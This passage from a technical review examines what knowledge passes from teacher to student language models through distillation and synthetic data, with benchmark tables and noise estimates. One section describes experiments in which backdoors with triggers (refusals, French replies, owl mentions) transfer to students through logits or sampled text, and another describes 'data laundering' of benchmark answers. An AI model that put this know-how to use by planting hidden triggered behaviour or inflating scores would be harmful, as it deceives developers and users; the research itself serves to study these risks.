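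The table shows each student's starting score and how many percentage points it gained or lost.

| Student | Start | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.20% | +3.07 | +2.06 | +3.07 | +5.60 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.26% | +3.54 | +3.03 | +5.05 | +3.54 |
| Gemma-4B | 29.29% | +2.02 | −0.50 | +6.57 | +6.57 |
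| Gemma-2B | 25.25% | +4.04 | +3.03 | +4.55 | +3.54 |
| **ARC-Challenge** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.72% | +3.07 | +2.90 | +4.27 | +4.44 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.00% | +6.31 | +5.46 | +7.25 | +6.66 |
| Gemma-4B | 89.42% | −0.17 | −0.51 | +0.77 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-2B | 77.82% | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.34 | −0.94 |

GPQA scores rose in 15 of 16 cases, and ARC-Challenge scores rose clearly for Qwen but not for Gemma. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4B was already too good at ARC-Challenge to show much improvement. A simpler explanation, which also covers Gemma-2B, is that training on ARC-Challenge gave the Gemma teacher no measurable advantage to pass on. Its score was 89.42% before the training and 88.57% after.

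Training on the teacher's logits passed on no more benchmark knowledge than training on its text. On Dolly, both raised the average GPQA score by 4.81 points, and text did slightly better on ARC-Challenge. Withholding probabilities while publishing text would have given a developer no protection here.

The researchers ran controls in all four channels, with an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, but only for Qwen3-0.6B.

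| Channel | Control | Student | Difference | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond (teacher 56.57%)** | | | | |
| Numbers, text | 28.28% | 29.80% | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Numbers, logits | 28.28% | 29.29% | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Dolly, text | 26.26% | 31.31% | 5.05 | 0.17 |
| Dolly, logits | 25.76% | 29.80% | 4.04 | 0.13 |
| **ARC-Challenge (teacher 80.63%)** | | | | |
| Numbers, text | 47.44% | 56.31% | 8.87 | 0.27 |
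| Numbers, logits | 51.96% | 55.46% | 3.50 | 0.12 |
| Dolly, text | 49.23% | 57.25% | 8.02 | 0.26 |
| Dolly, logits | 48.98% | 56.66% | 7.68 | 0.24 |

### How many questions a result rests on

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $N$ questions, it is

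$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, an accuracy of 26% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.74/198}$, or 3.1 percentage points. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.5 points.

The difference between two models' scores includes the uncertainty of both. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference on GPQA would be about 4.4 points. But models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error. Wang (2025) examined many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the difference in such a paired comparison has about the same standard error as one model's score. By that rule, a difference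 on GPQA has to reach about 6 points, or roughly two standard errors, to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

None of the four GPQA differences between student and control reaches the threshold. The largest, 5.05 points, is ten questions. Among the gains over starting scores, only Gemma-4B's two gains of 6.57 points reach it, and those students had no control. Fifteen of the 16 changes were positive, which is some evidence of an effect, but much weaker evidence than 15 independent successes would be. All the students answered the same 198 questions, they had only two teachers between them, and number sequences from an ordinary teacher also raised the score by 2 points.

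The GPQA teachers had also seen the answers. Mansurov and colleagues trained them on GPQA's main set of 448 questions, and according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, that set includes the 198 Diamond questions. Any real gain could therefore come from memorised answers, with no improvement in science. Mansurov and colleagues shuffled the options, so remembering that an answer was "C" would not have helped. They describe this part of their study as controlled contamination.

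The ARC-Challenge evidence is stronger. Its teachers trained on a separate set of 1,119 questions, so they had no test answers to pass on. Three of the four differences for Qwen3-0.6B are between 7.7 and 8.9 points, or 90 to 104 questions. The smallest of these is more than five standard errors by Wang's rule, and nearly four if the scores are treated as independent.

But the standard error accounts only for the choice of questions. Training the same student again with a different random seed could also change its score, and Mansurov and colleagues trained each student only once. The four controls for ARC-Challenge had the same ordinary teacher, and their scores ranged from 47.44% to 51.96%, but their transfer sets and training targets also differed.

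The number-sequence result is also surprising given other work. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained Qwen students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. Students with the smallest LoRA correction named cats 87% of the time, while students with all their weights trained did so 3% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights on only 3,000 sequences, and their student, Qwen3-0.6B, couldn't have started from its larger teacher's weights. Tang and colleagues found that preferences seldom pass through numbers between models of different sizes. The ARC-Challenge experiment needs to be repeated with several seeds before anyone relies on it. The Dolly results are easier to accept because ordinary prose can carry faint meaning that different models share.

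It is also unclear what the students learned. Training on ARC-Challenge raised the Qwen teacher's score by only 6.91 points, from 73.72% to 80.63%, but Qwen3-0.6B beat its control by more than that in three channels. The researchers had trained the teacher to reply with a single letter, using the same template as the test. The students may have partly learned to choose among lettered options, which could help a small model that already knew some school science more than it helped the teacher. In that case, the training would again have strengthened a weak skill. A test with open-ended science questions could distinguish gains in science knowledge from gains in answering multiple-choice questions.

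The students that started as copies of their Qwen teacher recovered more of its advantage. On ARC-Challenge, they recovered between 0.42 and 0.64 of the gap between their starting score and the teacher's. But the gap is so narrow that a difference of one percentage point changes that fraction by 0.14.

### Earlier work on data laundering

Some of the same researchers had reported much larger gains in 2024. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov and colleagues trained a two-layer version of BERT, an early language model, on GPQA Diamond until it scored 95.45%. They then trained a student of the same design to match the teacher's scores for the answer options in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The student reached 73.94% on GPQA, averaged over three runs, while a model of the same size trained on the medical questions without the teacher scored 25.76%. The student therefore closed 69% of the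 gap between that baseline and the teacher. The baseline is not a true control, because that model had no teacher.

The content of the medical questions mattered surprisingly little. When the researchers replaced every question and option with random characters, the student scored 48.99%. The score fell to 28.65%, little more than one standard error above guessing, only when all the text was one repeated letter. The knowledge also persisted when each student taught the next. The fifth student scored 72.22%, or 54.04% if the training gave some weight to the correct medical answers.

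These students trained on the teacher's scores for four answer options, the same kind of output that the GPQA test used. The students that learned pet breeds from photographs of food were in a similar position. Students that train on number sequences lack this direct link between training and test. Larger models also gained much less in the 2024 study. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters scored 39.39%, although its teacher had learned all the answers.

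### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are a hard test of distillation because the student has to learn both the behaviour and its trigger from ordinary teacher text that shows neither.

Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and the teachers refused at least 98.5% of these requests. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% on average, compared with 2.2% for the original models. Students trained on logits refused 20.5% on average and 85.5% at most. Benchmark knowledge had passed about equally well through text and logits, but the backdoors passed only through logits.

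Dubiński and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its probabilities for number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never when the name was male or missing, which agrees with Mansurov's logit results. But a student trained only on sampled numbers also acquired the backdoor, answering in French on 8.5% of prompts with female names at the end of training.

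Mansurov and colleagues gave each student 3,000 examples, while the student that learned the French backdoor from sampled numbers had 4.5 million and gave its first French answers only after about 3.4 million. A failure with 3,000 examples is therefore not evidence that sampled text can't carry a backdoor. The training method may also have contributed, because Feng and colleagues found that students need far more data to pick up a preference when all their weights are trained.

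Text can need many more examples than logits to transmit a hidden behaviour. Suppose the behaviour raises the probability of some token from 0.010 to 0.011. A student that receives the probabilities can learn of the difference from one position. A student that receives only samples has to estimate it from how often the token appears, and the standard error of that frequency is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99/n}$ after $n$ samples. The difference of 0.001 equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 40,000. Real students combine evidence from many tokens at once, so this number is only an illustration.

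Experiments with preferences fit this account. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, reusing a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. Repetition did not help in this way with sampled numbers.

Withholding probabilities should therefore make it harder for a student to inherit a backdoor from a modest amount of text. It does much less to prevent weak skills from being strengthened, because letter counting passed through 11,000 sampled answers. A student may also inherit a backdoor's behaviour without the trigger that activates it. In a small informal test, *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, a teacher talked about owls only after a trigger word. Its students mentioned owls more often than the controls did, with or without the trigger word.

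## Labels compared with generated explanations

A developer can often train a better student for a narrow task by asking the teacher to explain each label. Suppose a headline is about a ratings agency raising a mining company to BBB−. The label, "Credit Rating Action", takes a few tokens. An explanation might also include the fact that BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating, and the argument that the headline can't be about earnings because it contains no profit figure. The student doesn't need the fact to choose this label. The argument rules out an alternative, a way of reasoning that would also help in a chemistry exam.

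Explanations also give the student far more text than labels do. If a label takes 2 tokens and an explanation takes 600, then 200,000 headlines provide 400,000 tokens of labels or 120 million tokens of explanation, most of it ordinary English. If a student does better on a general test after training on explanations, it may have learned facts from them, or it may just have had more practice with language.

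### Weighting the label and the explanation

With those lengths, averaging the loss over all tokens would give the label only 2/602 of the weight, or 0.3%. The student could learn to write fluent explanations and still choose the wrong class. Ghita and colleagues found that this ordinary average failed when they distilled the teacher's logits over explanations, so they averaged the two parts separately and blended the results:

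$$L = \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in \text{label}} \ell_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in \text{explanation}} \ell_t$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of label and explanation tokens, and $\ell_t$ is the loss at token $t$. At $\lambda = 1$ the student learns only from the label, and at $\lambda = 0$ only from the explanation. At 0.5, a value that Ghita and colleagues used, the label counts as much as the whole explanation, so each of its 2 tokens has 300 times the weight of an explanation token. At 0.9, the ratio is 2,700.

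A higher $\lambda$ should weaken the influence of any off-task material in the explanations, but the student still trains on every sentence unless $\lambda$ is exactly 1.

### Four ways to train a headline classifier

In the headline-classification study, the half-size student scored 40.30 on MMLU before distillation, and its teacher, Qwen3-32B, scored 83.61. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question, the student scored 17.17 and the teacher 65.54. Ghita and colleagues then trained copies of this student in four ways, using only headlines from the 35-class task.

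| Training method | Weights trained | General knowledge after training |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, with LoRA | Small correction | Stayed close to the starting scores |
| Labels, with teacher's logits | All layers | Fell below the starting scores, and further with more headlines |
| Explanations and labels, with LoRA | Small correction | Rose, and was highest of all with the most headlines |
| Explanations and labels, with teacher's logits | All layers | Rose |

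Explanations raised general knowledge under both training methods, while labels never did. The two logit methods give the cleaner comparison because they train the same weights. The two LoRA methods used corrections of different ranks in different parts of the model, which may account for some of the difference between their results.

Even the logit comparison has a weakness, because the student trained on label logits also became unreliable at its own task. Its accuracy on headlines peaked at 50,000 to 100,000 examples and had collapsed by 400,000. Its loss of general knowledge may therefore be a result of unstable training rather than an effect that labels always have.

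Ghita and colleagues also found that temperatures above 1 drastically reduced performance, unlike in Hinton's digit experiments. A developer of a similar classifier would have a reason to keep the temperature low, which leaves less information in the teacher's small probabilities.

### Student size and general knowledge

A further experiment pruned the student in stages and trained it on explanations and logits after each stage. The table shows results for one pruning schedule, with the teacher and an unpruned copy for comparison. The task score is macro F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases for each class, then averages over the classes. The teacher scores 1 because its own answers are the correct labels.

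| Model | Size relative to teacher | Task F1 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 1.00 | 83.61 | 65.54 |
| Unpruned copy, trained on headlines | 100% | 0.85 | about 82 | 57–59 |
| Student after first cut | 73% | 0.77 | 71.96 | 49.05 |
| Student after second cut | 50% | 0.77 | 51.42 | 24.97 |
| Student after third cut | 31% | 0.75 | 37.33 | 13.58 |
| Student after fourth cut | 16% | 0.77 | 25.54 | 9.16 |
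| Student after fifth cut | 5% | 0.64 | 24.95 | 5.92 |

As the student shrank from 73% to 16% of the teacher's size, its task score hardly changed, but its MMLU score fell from 72 to roughly the level of guessing. A different schedule, with four equal cuts, produced the best classifier at 16%, with an F1 of about 0.78 and an MMLU score of 26 to 27. A good headline classifier evidently needs very little of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

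Training on headlines lowered the unpruned copy's MMLU score by less than 2 points, so pruning must account for most of the students' losses. Ghita and colleagues conclude that such training does not materially damage general knowledge, but the drop of 7 to 9 points on MMLU-Pro gives some reason to doubt this.

They also suggest that the student's final size determines how much general knowledge it keeps. That seems right for students pruned and trained in this way, but a small model can hold a lot of general knowledge. The 16% student has 5.24 billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B is a third of that size, and it answered 73.72% of ARC-Challenge correctly before Mansurov and colleagues trained it. Pruning removed knowledge that a model of the student's size could have held, and training on 200,000 headlines with explanations did not restore it.

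A student can also know more than its score suggests, as with the student trained only on 7s and 8s. Under one schedule, a student's task F1 fell to 0.10, although its class probabilities were about as good as those of students scoring above 0.7. It had probably stopped writing its labels in the expected form, and the next round of pruning and training brought its F1 back to 0.73. The MMLU scores at 16% are less likely to be misleading in this way, because every schedule ended near chance.

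### Knowledge conveyed or reactivated

The half-size student consists of layers and neurons taken from the teacher, so it may have held the knowledge before distillation, like the linear student that already had the third weight. Pruning can break the connections a model uses to retrieve a fact without erasing the fact, and training on explanations might repair those connections.

The results at 16% favour this account. If explanations of headlines taught general knowledge, the smallest students should have learned some of it too. But severe pruning may have left them unable to learn it, so this evidence is weak.

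The half-size student from the staged experiment scored 51.42, about 11 points above the untrained student. That gain is a quarter of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher, but it doesn't accurately measure how much of the gap was recovered, because the untrained student is not a control. Some of the gain may also come from pruning in stages.

Breaking down the MMLU gains by subject would be an easy first check. If the explanations convey facts, the gains should be largest in accounting, economics and law. Similar gains in anatomy and algebra would suggest that the student had recovered abilities it already had.

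A decisive test would need a control student whose teacher writes equally fluent explanations but lacks the knowledge being tested. Nobody has a copy of Qwen3-32B that writes well about finance but knows nothing else in MMLU. Researchers could instead prune the student first, then teach invented facts to only one of two copies of the teacher. Both copies would explain the same headlines. The student couldn't have retained the invented facts from before pruning, so any advantage over the control would have to come through the explanations. Ghita and colleagues used one teacher throughout, so their study can't determine whether explanations pass on a teacher's other knowledge.

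### Students that start from random weights

A student with random weights has no earlier knowledge to reactivate. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, trained such students on 3.2 million maths questions with worked solutions. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. A pre-trained Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 2.4% before the same training and 90.1% after it. The developers of the training set had removed questions that closely resembled test questions, so the student can't have relied only on memorised answers.

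Written reasoning can therefore teach a model a difficult skill from scratch, as well as reactivate one it already has. But this took millions of examples on the subject being tested, and a headline classifier's explanations would rarely discuss chemistry.

### Specialisation and forgetting

Training on explanations can also lower a student's scores on other subjects. In an early study, *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) used an OpenAI model to write about 130,000 solutions to school maths problems, and trained FlanT5 models on those solutions. They tested the students on GSM8K, which has the same kind of problem, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives scores before and after training.

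| Student's parameters | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | BIG-Bench Hard, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

Fu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which specialisation moves a small model's limited capacity from general abilities to the target skill. The largest student kept more of its answer-only score, which fits that account.

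The zeros are harder to explain by lack of capacity. BIG-Bench Hard includes yes-or-no questions, so even a student that knew nothing would get some right if it answered in the expected form. Students' scores with written reasoning had also fallen to zero by an early checkpoint, when their maths had only begun to improve. The students probably stopped responding properly to that type of prompt, and may have kept more of the underlying ability than the scores show. Such a result could mislead a developer who relied on specialisation to remove an unwanted skill.

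In 2023, many developers hoped to copy ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that crowd workers rated about 70% of their imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The student models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and frequent use of lists, but not its knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fell from 20% to 15% after training on a broad collection of ChatGPT's conversations.

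The same model rose to 27% after training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. ChatGPT scored 31%. Such a small set can't have covered most of the facts in the test, so the student probably learned to give short answers from what it already knew. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that modest fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to retrieve knowledge it already has. They trained on at most 150 million tokens and thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a dataset closer in size to those used for pre-training.

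### From maths solutions to other subjects

Maths is convenient for testing whether reasoning transfers, because researchers can easily discard solutions with wrong answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on correct maths solutions written by Qwen3-32B. One student received solutions from the teacher's thinking mode, which writes out long reasoning, and another received solutions written with that mode off. A third model had no teacher and learned by reinforcement learning (RL), attempting the problems itself and receiving a reward for each correct answer.

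| Test | Before training | Solutions without thinking | Solutions with thinking | RL, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 32.3 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 23.5 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
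| Non-reasoning tasks (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Training on maths solutions with thinking raised the student's science score by 13.3 points, or about 26 of the 198 questions. This is a clear off-task gain, and more than double the gain from solutions without thinking. But the model trained without a teacher gained 15.1 points. Its training method was different, so it isn't a control student, but it shows that a gain of this size doesn't require any knowledge from a teacher. The student probably already had much of the science knowledge and needed training in working through problems.

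Planning scores rose by more than 50 points whichever way the model was trained. Because the improvement was so large in every case, it probably reflects learning to answer in the required form. Across the four reasoning tests outside maths, the student trained on thinking solutions improved by 15 points on average, but by less than 1 point when planning is excluded. Its programming and medical scores fell.

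The same student's average score on tasks that need little reasoning fell by more than half. On HaluEval, where the model must judge whether an answer contains invented facts, its score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Random yes-or-no answers would score far higher, so here too the student may have stopped answering in the right form. Huan and colleagues found that training on solutions changed the model's internal activations and word probabilities much more than RL did, and they attribute the losses to this drift.

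The teacher's explanations can also contain steps that a student is better off not learning. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) reports that students generally did better and wrote less when their training solutions contained no failed steps.

### Methods pass more easily than facts

On-policy distillation seems to transfer reasoning between subjects more reliably. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students answered only programming or science questions, while a teacher supplied probabilities for each token. Their maths generally improved, even on problems in Chinese and on long problems made by joining several shorter ones. Training on ordinary instruction-following prompts also improved maths. Changing the teacher affected the results more than changing the subject of the questions, which suggests the gains came at least partly from the teacher and not just from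 practice. Developers therefore can't assume that a student given only programming prompts will learn nothing about maths.

Filtering explanations by topic may not be enough either. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) used five base models to compare training solutions that shared a topic with the test problems against solutions that shared a method with them. The same-method solutions helped more in all 40 comparisons, although the same-topic solutions were closer to the test problems in wording. By the same logic, a filter that removes every explanation about a forbidden subject could leave in others that teach the methods used in that subject.

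He and colleagues suggest why students learn reasoning from a teacher more easily than facts. Their teachers were much more certain of the next token in maths and instruction-following text than in general web text. For the facts the teacher was least certain of, distillation pushed the student towards the correct token only about half as strongly as ordinary training did. Distillation still improved reasoning in the pre-trained students whose factual recall suffered. Similarly, the students that Borkar and colleagues distilled recited few memorised passages but predicted new text better than models trained in the ordinary way.

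These results concern facts that a student has to learn from the teacher's probabilities. A fact written out in hundreds of explanations is easier to learn, because the student sees the words themselves.

### The cost of withholding explanations

A developer could avoid these risks by training on labels alone, but the student may then perform worse on its own task. In the headline study, the half-size student trained on explanations and logits had the highest F1 of the four. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students that operate websites completed 41.5% of test tasks after training on a teacher's actions and reasoning, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone.

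The student did worse with shortened reasoning than with none. The teacher's passages averaged about 1,000 characters. Cutting them off at 500 characters lowered the success rate to 31.0%, and cutting them off at 250 lowered it to 26.8%, probably because the student learned to stop partway through its reasoning. Giving the teacher a larger thinking budget didn't help. Its passages were no longer than before, possibly because it now summarised its reasoning instead of writing it out, and its student completed only 24.4% of tasks. A developer who wants to remove off-task material from explanations would therefore do better to rewrite them as shorter, complete arguments than to cut them at a fixed length, though the rewritten versions would need to be tested separately.

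## Synthetic corpora and the teacher's own knowledge

A synthetic corpus of millions of documents can contain far more facts than a set of headline explanations. How many of those facts come from the generating model's memory depends largely on whether it had a source text to work from.

### One passage, two corpora

Suppose that a developer's collection of web pages includes this invented passage:

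> The Harrow Lane tannery replaced oak bark with chromium salts in 1911. Hides that had needed a year in the pits were ready within days.

In grounded rephrasing, the generating model rewrites a given passage, perhaps as a question and answer: "When did the Harrow Lane tannery stop using oak bark? In 1911, when it changed to chromium salts." In generator-driven synthesis, the model receives only a topic, such as leather tanning, and a request for a textbook page. It might write that chromium salts link the collagen fibres in a hide, and that one form of the metal, chromium(VI), causes cancer.

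| Fact | Source passage | Grounded rephrasing | Generator-driven synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tannery changed its method in 1911 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chromium salts work faster than oak bark | Yes | Yes | Probably, from memory |
| Chromium salts link collagen fibres | No | Only if the model adds it | Yes, from memory |
| Chromium(VI) causes cancer | No | Only if the model adds it | Yes, from memory |

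The last two facts can enter the corpus only through the generating model, whereas the date must come from the web page unless the model has memorised that page.

Real prompts often fall between these two extremes. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen of them in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* One tells the generator to restate only what is in the text. Another asks for a list of frequently asked questions, some of which the generator may have to infer, so an answer about the dangers of chromium would fit the instructions. A third asks for a maths problem with a worked solution, something few web pages contain.

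Generators also add material that their source doesn't support. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter model turn 1,000 web documents into questions and answers. A second model rated only 34.8% of the results as faithful to the source and 57.0% as having wrong or unsupported answers. Training the generator with a reward for faithfulness raised the faithful share to 96.1%. Many of the unsupported answers were probably mistakes, since a model of this size stores relatively little knowledge. A larger generator's additions would more often be true.

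### Generator size and the quality of rephrased text

If rephrasing passed on much of a generator's own knowledge, students should learn more from larger generators, which know more. Niklaus and colleagues tested this with five Gemma 3 models, the largest 100 times the size of the smallest. Each rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens of educational web text as maths problems. The researchers then trained students from random weights on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half original. The table shows the students' average scores on 12 benchmarks.

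| Student's parameters | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Moving from the smallest generator to the 1-billion-parameter one helped every student. With larger generators, scores went up and down without a clear trend. Training with different random seeds changed scores by about 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the largest student's gain of 0.21 points from the 12-billion-parameter generator could be due to the seed alone.

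The plateau did not hold for every prompt. With one prompt, which tells the generator to plan like an expert before improving a draft, the 4-billion-parameter generator scored 14.58 and the 1-billion-parameter one scored 13.72. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that the instructions were too complicated for the smaller model.

Other studies also found a plateau, but at different model sizes. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that rephrasings by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were better training material than those by a 3-billion-parameter one. Rephrasings by a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than the 8-billion model's, and were worse for one of the two rewriting styles.

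*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) describes BeyondWeb, a rephrasing method from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Students trained on text rephrased by a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for a 3-billion-parameter rephraser and 49.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers also compared four generators from different families with the same prompt.

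| Generator | Generator's own score | Score of a student trained on its rephrasings |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.0% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |

A student trained without synthetic text scored 45.5%, so all four generators helped by similar amounts. The weakest generator produced the best training text, but four models are too few to show that weaker generators are better in general.

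A teacher's skill at rewriting seems to matter more than its knowledge. When Niklaus and colleagues compared six model families at roughly the same size, the best training text came from SmolLM2, whose developers had trained it on rewriting tasks. Only 68% of the maths problems in a sample of SmolLM2's output had complete solutions, compared with 100% for Qwen 3, but its text was much more varied. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began with the word "Problem".

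### What the plateau can hide

These results suggest, but don't prove, that rephrasing passes on little of a large generator's extra knowledge. The average benchmark score can stay flat while some scores rise and others fall, as happened with Niklaus's 1.2-billion-parameter student.

| Generator | Average | SQuAD v2 (reading) | GSM8K (school maths) | TriviaQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 | 12.70 |
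| 1B | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 | 14.50 |
| 4B | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 | 15.03 |
| 12B | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 | 14.84 |
| 27B | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 | 13.79 |

Maths scores rose with every increase in generator size. The average score fell between the 1-billion and 27-billion generators only because reading scores dropped by almost 12 points. The maths prompt requires the generator to work out a solution that the source doesn't contain, so in this case the generator's own ability may reach the student.

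TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, shows no such trend. The student trained on text from the 27-billion-parameter generator scored slightly lower than the student of the 1-billion-parameter generator. But all five students answered few questions correctly, and none of the 12 benchmarks focuses on rare facts, where large generators should have the biggest advantage.

The training runs were also short. A student trained on 21 billion tokens may not encounter a rare fact often enough to learn it, even if the generator includes it. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 10 trillion tokens, almost 500 times as many.

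Benchmark scores also seem to suffer little from a lot of bad training text, since SmolLM2's incomplete solutions made the best training material. Extra true statements in that text may therefore not raise scores much either. A more direct test would be to teach invented facts to only one of two copies of the generator, as suggested for the headline explanations.

### Rewriting the same documents many times

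Some experiments show that rephrasing training text can help a student even when it adds no new facts. Yu and Xiong gave a student with 400 million parameters only 0.8 billion tokens of web text. Repeating that text stopped helping after about 14 passes, at an average score of 46.75%. A student with the same web text plus faithful rewrites reached 50.27%, and one with unlimited fresh web text reached 51.21%. The rewrites closed 79% of the gap between repeated and fresh text.

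Without the faithfulness reward, the rewrites closed only 39% of the gap. The generator's unsupported additions evidently didn't make up for the lost accuracy. A more knowledgeable generator might have done better without the reward, because more of its additions would have been true.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. A 300-million-parameter student trained on the original documents and the rewrites predicted unseen web text as well as if it had been trained on 1.48 times as much original text. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadoc" raised this figure to 1.64.

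A different kind of megadoc raised it to 1.80. The researchers split each document into pieces and had the generator write a rationale at each break, explaining how the next piece follows from the previous ones. In the tannery passage, a rationale between the two sentences might explain that chromium links the fibres quickly, which would add one of the facts missing from the source. Kim and colleagues say they are more concerned about distillation from the generator here than they are with rephrasing.

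They still doubt that distillation explains all their gains. The synthetic text helped more when they made the student five times larger, which brought it closer to the generator's ability. They also point to earlier work in which a Llama model learned facts better by training on its own rephrasings, which can't contain knowledge from a stronger model. The second argument is more convincing, because a larger student may be better at absorbing whatever the generator adds.

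### Factual recall and reasoning

In generator-driven corpora, the generating model is the main source of facts. Microsoft's Phi series is the best-known example. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that Phi-1.5's developers chose 20,000 topics and used them to generate about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text. The only human-written part of the training data was 6 billion tokens of code.

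*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of synthetic data used for Phi-4. Many start from web pages, books or code, so this corpus mixes the two approaches. The developers also trained two experimental 13-billion-parameter models without any original web text. One was trained only on synthetic text, and the other on equal amounts of synthetic text and direct rewrites of web pages. The table compares both with Phi-3-medium, an earlier model of similar size trained on web and synthetic text.

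| Test | Synthetic text only | Synthetic text and web rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MATH (competition maths) | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | −14.8 | −7.7 |

The model trained only on synthetic text was better at programming and maths but much worse at recalling facts. Web rewrites halved that loss, presumably because they contain facts that a generator would seldom produce without a source text. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a developer who tested general knowledge only with multiple-choice questions would have missed the difference.

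The finished Phi-4 shows a similar contrast with its teacher, GPT-4o. It scored higher than GPT-4o on GPQA (56.1 against 50.6) and MATH (80.4 against 74.6), but much lower on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (3.0 against 39.4). Part of that gap arose because later training led Phi-4 to decline many questions it would have got wrong, according to Graphcore Research's summary of the *Phi-4 Technical Report*. The TriviaQA results come from models without this later training, so they are better evidence of weak recall.

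Cosmopedia, an open corpus from Hugging Face, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by Mixtral-8x7B. Niklaus and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter student on Cosmopedia and several other corpora.

| Corpus | ARC-Easy (school science) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM (filtered web text) | 15.26 | 13.76 |
| REWIRE (rewritten web text) | 14.87 | 11.60 |
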